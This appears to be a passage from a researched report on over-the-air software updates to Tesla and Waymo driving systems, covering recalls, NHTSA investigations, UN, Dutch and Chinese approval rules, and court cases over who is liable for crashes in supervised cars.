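Two earlier Tesla recalls concerned how the car itself drove. In October 2020, an update for the first users of Full Self-Driving Beta introduced a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass through some all-way stop junctions without stopping completely. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the car did this only under certain conditions. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal.

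The rolling-stop feature lasted 15 months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) records that Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused. An update then disabled the feature. This is about as complete as a software repair can be, because the car no longer rolled through junctions by itself and the driver did not have to do anything differently.

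The Full Self-Driving Beta recall of February 2023 was broader and harder to carry out. Fortune (2023) reported that it covered 362,758 cars. The software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane, fail to stop fully at stop signs and respond badly to changes in the speed limit. These were errors in things the car had to do on every trip, so Tesla had to make the software better at junctions rather than simply delete the behaviours. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* described the risk as a collision "if the driver does not intervene", so the driver remained the safeguard against any remaining errors.

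More than two years later, NHTSA was again collecting reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes. Tesla had released many versions by then, so the reports don't prove that the 2023 remedy failed when drivers first received it. But fixing one version doesn't guarantee that later versions will drive correctly.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

Those reports are part of a preliminary evaluation that NHTSA opened in October 2025. It covers about 2.9 million cars and is separate from the Autopilot query. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla went through a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some incidents, the car stopped at the light and then moved off while the light was still red. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes or crossed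 double yellow lines.

NHTSA is examining whether any driver could have supervised these manoeuvres. A driver who sees the car waiting at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off, and it may be in the junction before the driver can stop it. Some lane changes into oncoming traffic also seem to have happened with little warning. A stricter attention check would not help much, because even an attentive driver needs time to react.

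Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there. That repair may be very local, and investigators still have to determine whether it also stopped the cars from misreading similar lights elsewhere.

The evidence had grown by December 2025, when NHTSA's request for information cited 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla got an extension to 23 February 2026 for parts of its reply. It said that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and was answering two other large NHTSA requests at the same time (NHTSA, 2026). In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) described the investigation as under way, with a series of meetings between Tesla and the regulator, and no outcome seems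 to have followed.

### When the cameras cannot see

The other open investigation of Full Self-Driving is further along. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and alert the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in such conditions, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had expanded the review to about 3.2 million cars.

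NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work on a better detection system the next day.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that this update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even if it had prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. There may also have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data labelling made some hard to identify.

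The update to the detection system mainly lets the car warn the driver sooner when its cameras have poor visibility. The driver then has to take over. Tesla has also announced a way of processing raw camera signals that it says eliminates the effect of glare, which would be closer to a repair. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released this change or which cars had it.

Updates can weaken a warning too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) mentions a 2024 update that changed the alert for degraded driving from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. There may be a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that go off too often. NHTSA asked Tesla for the studies behind the decision.

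NHTSA also sent Tesla 15 examples of its public claims and asked whether each was accurate. They included a company post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes either claim has less reason to take over in fog, whatever the dashboard shows. The agency sent these questions on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. That appears to be the latest public step, and no recall is known to have resulted.

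### Cases that NHTSA closed

NHTSA has also treated updates, together with low harm, as a reason to take no further action. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone app. Across nearly 2.6 million cars, it knew of about 100 crashes, mostly into parked cars, garage doors and gates, and no injuries. Insurance Journal reported that Tesla had released several updates to help the car detect obstacles and blocked cameras. NHTSA based its decision on how rare and minor the crashes were, so the closure doesn't prove that the updates prevented many of them.

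The evidence is better for unexpected braking, in which a car slows sharply for no visible reason. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened an investigation in 2022, and Tesla sent updates early that year. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) lists 45 reports in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in July, citing the decline in reports and the low risk.

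Some of the decline may have come from owners who got used to the braking or stopped bothering to complain. But complaints are a fairly good measure of this fault, because drivers notice when their car brakes hard on an empty road. A driver who looks away for six seconds and doesn't crash has nothing to report, so complaints are a poor measure of inattention, and a drop in them would be weak evidence that the Autopilot recall had worked.

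### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's taxis have no supervising driver, so a remedy has to change what the car does. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too soon.

The cause was an update to another part of the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of how it happened:

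1. The cars already had a rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses.
2. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was in the way.
4. It then followed the old rule and moved on.

The rule had caused no such trouble before, so testing the new prediction method by itself might not have revealed the fault.

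Waymo responded quickly. It noticed the first case on 22 September through its own monitoring, identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It then filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Because Waymo owns the cars, no customer could postpone the update or leave it switched off.

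Yet the incidents continued after the update. The NTSB is investigating cases in Austin, Texas, from January 2026, about two months later. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

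Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). If so, later changes may have fixed what the November update did not. But a car is cited only if a camera or a police officer catches it, and schools were closed for much of that period. Waymo could have removed the cause it found while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

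### When an update is a repair

An update can repair a fault in how the software behaves if the new version behaves differently. The clearest case is a feature that the maker can simply remove, such as the rolling stop. Errors of judgement at junctions are harder to fix, because the car still has to cross junctions and a new version can make different errors there. For these errors, the maker has to show that the behaviour has stopped on the road, and test for it again with each later release. Waymo's remedy was aimed at the right problem, but whether it worked has to be judged by how the car behaved afterwards.

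When the fault is that people stop watching, an update can add warnings or it can also reduce how much depends on their watching. In the Autopilot recall, Tesla could have gone further by blocking Autosteer on roads with crossing traffic, as Ford does with its map for hands-free driving. That would have protected an inattentive driver at Williston or Delray Beach. But it would also have taken a feature away from owners who had paid for it and used it carefully, and it would not have prevented crashes on motorways. Lower maximum speeds would help on both kinds of road but would inconvenience owners to a similar degree.

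Warnings can still be useful, and the Autopilot update may have prevented some crashes. The share of cars that received the update is not evidence that it did, but the weekly mileage that NHTSA requested from Tesla in May 2024 could help establish whether it did.

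## Who checks an update before it reaches the road?

Suppose a carmaker sells a car that suggests lane changes on motorways and makes them only when the driver confirms. The company has finished an update that lets the car change lanes without confirmation, though the driver must still watch the road and remains responsible. In the United States, the company can send the update to every owner immediately. In the Netherlands, it first needs a public authority's agreement. In China, it must at least file the update with the government.

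### American makers certify their own cars

Carmakers in the United States declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes and airbags but not partial automation as such, so the lane-change release has no specific federal test to pass. According to the NTSB, the Transportation Department has issued four versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but all of them deal only with Level 3 and above and give no guidance on cars that depend on the driver's attention.

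The company still has a legal duty not to sell cars with defects that create an unreasonable risk, and a recall is expensive and embarrassing, so it has good reasons to test the release thoroughly. But it chooses the tests and decides which results are good enough.

After the release, NHTSA depends heavily on crash reports that it has required since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts.

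The 30-second rule keeps a crash in the data even if the driver or the car switched the system off just before impact. If our car starts a bad lane change and the driver grabs the wheel but still hits someone, the company has to report the crash. At 70 mph a car travels almost a kilometre in 30 seconds, so the rule also covers crashes that had nothing to do with the system, which NHTSA has to sort out later.

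The crash must also be serious enough. The order's third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed several requirements.

| What happened | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag deployed, with none of the above | Report within five days | Same |
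| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above: partial automation | Report within five days | No report |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above: Level 3 or higher | Report within five days | Same |
| Nothing to report in a month | Report saying so | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day reporting deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends for little benefit. The agency often took several days to follow up on a report, and companies usually contacted it directly about the worst crashes anyway. NHTSA now estimates that the paperwork takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, partly because companies have become quicker at it.

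That is a fair case for the longer deadline. Dropping the requirement to report tow-aways is a greater loss, at least for the lane-change release. A car that moves over when it shouldn't may sideswipe the car beside it, which can leave a vehicle undriveable without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital. Such crashes could be an early sign of a fault, and NHTSA no longer requires reports of them for partial automation.

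The public learns less about a crash than NHTSA does, because a company may ask the agency to keep confidential the system's version, whether the car was inside the system's operating domain, and the written account of the crash. If NHTSA agrees, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the crash happened before or after the lane-change release.

Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs until April 2028, but Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements* described a plan in 2025 to make it permanent. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to NHTSA's work.

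### Under UN rules, an authority decides first

In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. After an update, the car on the road may no longer match the one the authority tested. To address this, UN Regulation No 156, in force since 2021, requires each maker to have an audited process for managing updates. For every update, the maker must work out whether it affects an approved system and whether it adds to or changes the functions the vehicle had when it was approved.

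The regulation also introduced an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The maker must change the number when new software leads to an extended or new approval. The number identifies what an authority has approved, so two cars with the same number may run slightly different software.

Regulation No 171 contains the rules for partial automation itself. With both regulations in force, the lane-change release would go through these steps:

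1. The maker checks the release under its update process and finds that it changes an approved system.
2. It notifies the authority that granted the approval.
3. The authority decides whether to treat the change as a minor revision, extend the approval, ask for more tests first, or require a new approval.
4. Once the authority agrees, the maker sends out the release.
5. The maker monitors the cars and reports back at least once a year.

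The authority's ability to approve an update at step 3 has depended on the date. The original Regulation No 171, in force from September 2024, had full rules for lane changes that the driver commanded or confirmed. For lane changes that the car starts by itself and for hands-free driving, the United Nations set some general conditions but marked the detailed requirements "Reserved". An amendment supplied both sets of requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as adopted.

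Under the original conditions, the car may not start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. It must notify the driver of a planned manoeuvre, at least three seconds ahead where possible. It must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

Unlike the American reports, the yearly reports include the distance driven with the system on. A maker that changes the system significantly during the year must also report on each version separately. An authority could therefore compare crashes per kilometre before and after the lane-change release. In other respects the UN rules require less. They cover a crash only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds, and they don't require the authority to publish the reports.

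Prior approval is also only as strict as the rule it enforces. The original Regulation No 171 allows a system to count a driver as attentive again after a 0.2-second glance at the road, the same minimum that reset Ford's timer before the San Antonio crash. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short glances away from the road, but lets them propose how.

Regulation No 157 covers a narrower and more demanding case, conditional automation on motorways. When it took effect in 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h and a single lane. Germany approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot under it. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Because the human may look away, the regulation requires the car to record when the system was driving and when it prompted the human to take over. In June 2026 the UN's member countries adopted a general regulation for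 automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

### How Tesla's system reached Europe

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reported that the application relied on Regulation No 171 and on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Article 39 lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with a rule if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rule requires.

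RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 RDW test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. RDW compared test cars running the system with recent Teslas without it, and its own data specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics.

This is far more outside scrutiny than any American release of the system received before launch. But it can't have shown much about crashes, because 1.8 million kilometres would produce only about two police-reported crashes at the American average of about one every half-million miles. RDW must have relied largely on other measures, and it has not published the comparison, citing Tesla's commercially sensitive information.

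Under the approval's conditions, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it at once. Cameras check that they are watching the road, and the system temporarily locks them out if they repeatedly fail to do so. RDW also requires Tesla to report every month instead of the usual once a year.

By mid-June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres, or about 600 kilometres each. RDW reported no "relevant incidents" but did not define the term. The Volvo drivers in the 2024 attention study were most careful in their first weeks with a new system, so the cars were driven when supervision was probably at its best. The total distance is also too short to show much about the risk of death. At the US rate that Tesla quoted in 2016, one death for every 94 million miles, about 0.16 deaths would be expected over 24 million kilometres.

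RDW's description of the system became more cautious. In its first explanation, RDW wrote that strict monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, RDW was describing it as "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test.

EU-wide approval requires a vote of the member states, but each country can accept the Dutch decision sooner. Finland's transport agency was considering this in June, with particular attention to Finnish conditions (Traficom, 2026). By October, Tesla listed eight EU countries where the system was available, according to Lambert. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked whether anyone had tested the system outside the Netherlands and how well the cameras cope when a driver is holding something (*Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*).

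European Teslas run different software from American ones, and RDW warns against comparing the two. RDW reviews changes to the European version. Later in 2026, it assessed and approved a set of them, including the system's new name.

### China requires makers to file updates

China moved towards tighter control in February 2025, when its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and over-the-air updates for connected cars. A maker must file an update before sending it out. If the update changes the technical parameters under which the ministry admitted the model to the market, the maker must also get approval first. The lane-change release might or might not need approval, depending on what the maker had registered.

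In late March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a motorway barrier seconds after its assistance system warned the driver of an obstacle, and three people died. The following month, the ministry called in carmakers and, according to its public summary, told them to test their systems properly, make the limits clear and avoid exaggerated advertising. According to press accounts, officials also ruled out using customers to test unfinished versions. Such a ban would end public beta programmes like the one Tesla ran in the United States from 2020.

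A mandatory technical standard on software updates, similar in purpose to Regulation No 156, has applied to new models since January 2026. In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of another mandatory standard, for partial automation, which would require driver monitoring and road tests. The ministry proposed to apply it to new models from 2027.

### Small changes add up

Our maker could have reached the same result more gradually. In the first release, the car changes lanes only if the driver approves. In the second, it announces the lane change and goes ahead after ten seconds unless the driver objects. The third release shortens the wait to five seconds and the fourth to three. Anyone who compares the fourth release only with the third will see that the wait is two seconds shorter, but not that the car no longer needs the driver's approval, as it did in the first.

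The same thing can happen to measured safety. Suppose a checker accepts any release whose rate of dangerous lane changes is at most 5% higher than the previous release's, because the tests can't reliably detect a smaller difference. If ten releases in a row are each 5% worse, they all pass, but the final rate is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, times the original. A checker who compared each release with the originally approved version would have stopped the second, which is about 10% worse than that version.

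Tesla's 2019 safety claim had this kind of moving baseline. The company compared automated lane changes made without driver confirmation to those a driver had confirmed, not to lane changes that drivers made unaided.

| Rule or check | What it measures a new version against |
|---|---|
| US self-certification | Federal standards, none of which covers partial automation as such |
| Standing General Order | Nothing; it collects individual crashes |
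| Regulation No 156 | The functions present when an authority approved the vehicle |
| Regulation No 171 | Fixed limits, and the conditions on which the authority granted approval |
| Regulation No 157 | Fixed limits for conditional automation, and the approved type |
| Article 39 exemption | The level of safety that the waived rule would have provided |
| RDW's assessment of Tesla | Recent Teslas without the system |
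| China's 2025 notice | The technical parameters registered with the ministry |

On paper, the UN rules avoid the worst of the problem because, under Regulation No 156, the reference point for an update is the approval rather than the previous software version. But the manufacturer makes that comparison first, and the authority may never examine a change that the manufacturer judges irrelevant. Regulation No 171 doesn't specify whether an authority that has extended an approval should judge the next change against the original conditions or the extended ones. It also doesn't require anyone to assess the combined effect of a series of minor revisions.

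Fixed limits are the better protection because they don't change with each release. The three-second notice in Regulation No 171 would stop our maker from shortening its countdown further, although the words "where possible" leave room for exceptions. Fixed limits can also restrict a system that has improved, so somebody has to revise them from time to time.

The limits have also moved in steps. Within two years of the original Regulation No 171 taking effect, the UN's member countries adopted two sets of amendments that widened it. A further proposal would let drivers keep their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026)). At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough before the regulation was changed again. The chair of the drafting group replied that each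 phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). The chair of the wider working party said it would welcome safety data from any country.

Norway's representative raised a similar question and objected that the new permissions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The baseline problem appears in the rules too. Each amendment modestly extends the last, but together they have taken partial automation from lane changes that the driver must confirm to hands-free ones that the car starts by itself, without changing the driver's responsibility.

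### Does prior approval delay safety fixes?

Carmakers object that an authority that holds back risky updates will also hold back repairs. Waymo updated every affected car within eight weeks of noticing its school-bus fault. If it had needed a regulator's consent, the cars might have kept passing buses for longer. Waiting for approval also delays new features. If Tesla's system makes a supervised car safer, Dutch drivers went without that benefit for 18 months while RDW ran its tests.

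The 18 months are a poor guide to how long a repair would take, though, because RDW was examining a whole system for the first time. Regulation No 171 lets an authority accept a minor revision by reviewing documents, without new tests. How much the carmakers' objection matters depends on how quickly authorities do this in practice. A small authority facing a new release every few weeks could easily become a bottleneck.

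Regulators could reduce the conflict by treating updates differently based on how they change the car's authority. A carmaker could immediately release any update that only removes an ability or adds a warning, and notify the regulator afterwards. Tesla's removal of the rolling stop would qualify, while the lane-change release would have to wait for review.

Some updates would be hard to sort this way. The Waymo release that caused the school-bus fault only changed how the cars predicted traffic and gave them no new ability. A regulator who looked only at the update's purpose would probably have approved it, so the maker would still have to test the whole car's behaviour after changes that seem unrelated to the car's decision authority.

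## Who is held responsible when a supervised car crashes?

Approval rules govern whether an update may reach the road, but they don't determine who is responsible for a crash. In the United States, prosecutors can charge the driver, and victims can sue both the driver and the carmaker. Because drivers of partly automated cars remain formally in charge, they could take the blame for crashes they had little chance to prevent.

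In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had only limited power to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The official report cited the crew's actions, their training and this kind of feedback, but American news reports concentrated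 on the pilots.

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she did not expect every automated system to create a scapegoat. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the blame went to the manufacturer. A supervising driver has more control than they did, since the driver can usually see the hazard and brake.

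Elish also discusses Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" on automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. Signalling makes the lane change the driver's decision, but owners who later switched the confirmation off remained just as responsible.

### Two drivers in criminal court

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was looking down shortly before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

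Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the test software was driving. Yet Elish recounts that the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver could be charged. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' probation.

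Vasquez was not powerless, since she had a brake pedal and her job was to watch the road. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, and a few months before the crash it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB criticised both Uber's safety management and Vasquez's inattention. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, which is close to what Elish had feared.

Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary owner, was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in December 2019 when the car left a motorway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Los Angeles prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. It was probably the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

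Riad's case fits the crumple zone less well. Tesla released its traffic-light feature four months after the crash, so stopping at the light was entirely his job. But Tesla's software let him use Autopilot in places with traffic lights.

A civil jury can find a driver two-thirds at fault and a company one-third, as one did in Miami in 2025. A criminal court can only convict or acquit each defendant, and it can't assign any guilt to a company that prosecutors have not charged.

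### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a 2019 Model S partly to help with his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo in Florida. On 25 April 2019 he was driving the last few miles on a two-lane road without a central divider. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what happened next:

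1. On this road Autopilot limited itself to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. The car kept steering, and about 66 seconds before the crash it displayed a notice that cruise control would not brake.
2. He dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it.
3. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not apply the emergency brakes.
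4. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert.
5. The car crossed the junction and struck the Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it.

The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

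McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, so he understood that he was formally responsible. But he also thought, wrongly, that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and only this belief bears on whether it felt safe to reach for a phone.

Tesla also had plenty of warning about him. In three months of ownership he got 23 "strikeouts" for ignoring the car's alerts. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

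### A third of the fault and most of the money

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla and separately settled with McGee. They argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for and because it did too little to monitor them. They also said that the car should have braked for the Tahoe and that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but sent the design and warning claims to a jury. She wrote that McGee's admission of fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to ...". Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that she let the warning claim proceed partly because the risks might be hard to find in a touchscreen manual.

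In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

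Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026 and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

This outcome doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone well. Both sides agreed that McGee had more control than anyone else in the last few seconds, and the jury assigned him most of the fault. But it also held the manufacturer responsible for designing a system that let him keep driving this way.

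Crash data affected the case too. Tesla (2025) complained that the court had let the plaintiffs' lawyers suggest a cover-up, even though Bloom had rejected an accusation that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla two months later for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without such data, a jury may have little evidence beyond the driver's confession.

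### The arguments on appeal

Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, which does not appear to have ruled as of December 2026. The attorneys general of all three states support Tesla, as do several business groups. The fullest supporting argument is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other industry associations joined.

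Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks and leaving that alternative out made the product unsafe. Under both tests, a court must judge the product by what was technically possible when the maker built it.

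The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that Tesla had no duty to include features that were not yet standard. The plaintiffs said the car should have had a map-based limit on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber contends that the industry did not customarily offer any of these in 2019, so buyers would not have expected them.

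The argument is strongest for automatic braking. Tesla told the trial court that no car at the time could brake automatically for objects outside its lane and off the road. It also said that none of the most advanced 2019 models it tested could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. Braking for objects beside the road would also cause more false alarms.

The argument is weaker for the map and the camera because, although both were unusual, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with them since 2017. The NTSB had also asked Tesla for safeguards of both kinds that year. Tesla replies that the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car with all three features.

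The plaintiffs argued that a car with Autopilot needs these safeguards, though they did not say that every car does. The Chamber warns that a maker could therefore reduce its risk in court by offering no driver assistance at all, and that the public would lose technology that saves lives. But a feature that changes how people drive can make a new safeguard necessary. In a car that does not steer itself, a driver who looks at the floor will start to drift off course within seconds, whereas a driver using Autopilot can usually do so without anything going wrong.

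The hardest question in the case is whether Autopilot changed what McGee did. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him in any car and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. One of the experts, Missy Cummings, thought his complacency about what the car could do caused the crash, but she had no study showing that the word "Autopilot" confused drivers.

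The evidence about strikeouts is more convincing. Cummings argued that McGee would probably have been unable to use Autopilot that day under Tesla's 2023 recall, which suspends it for a week after repeated strikeouts. Tesla says that judging a 2019 car by later standards is hindsight. That is fair for hardware, but Tesla could have lengthened the suspension with a software update at any time before the crash. Florida's rule about the date of manufacture is an awkward fit for a car that receives updates, because it suits products that don't change after they are built.

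On the claim about warnings, the Chamber says nobody needs to be told that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous. That is true, but it's less obvious that a car can detect a parked vehicle and then fail to brake for it.

Tesla's best argument may be against the punitive damages. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, a lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts' decisions on questions of state law, but Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages.

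Even if punitive damages are allowed, Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which permits up to $387 million. Tesla and its supporters would apply it only to Tesla's share. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% at fault for $1 million in losses. Under Bloom's approach, the company would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times as much.

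The table shows what Tesla would pay under the main possible rulings, leaving aside its separate request to reduce the compensatory damages.

| Ruling | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Constitutional limit equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
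| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

State legislatures can also change who pays. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Earlier verdicts and settlements

Tesla won the first two jury trials over Autopilot, both in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street. In October, a Riverside County jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed Micah Lee and seriously injured his two passengers. The jurors deliberated for four days and split nine to three, although Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says they had "no trouble" clearing Tesla because the driver had been drinking.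 The two sides disagreed about whether Autopilot had been on.

The plaintiffs in those trials had been in the Teslas or were related to someone who had, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. They had accepted no warnings and gained nothing from the technology, so Tesla's argument that the driver knew the rules was a weaker defense against their claim. That may help explain the different result, though three verdicts are too few to show a pattern.

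Most cases never reach a jury. Tesla settled with the family of the driver who died at Mountain View just before the trial was due to start in 2024. It settled two more cases in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The first, settled in June, concerned a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving. The second, settled in September, concerned a Model S that hit a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother.

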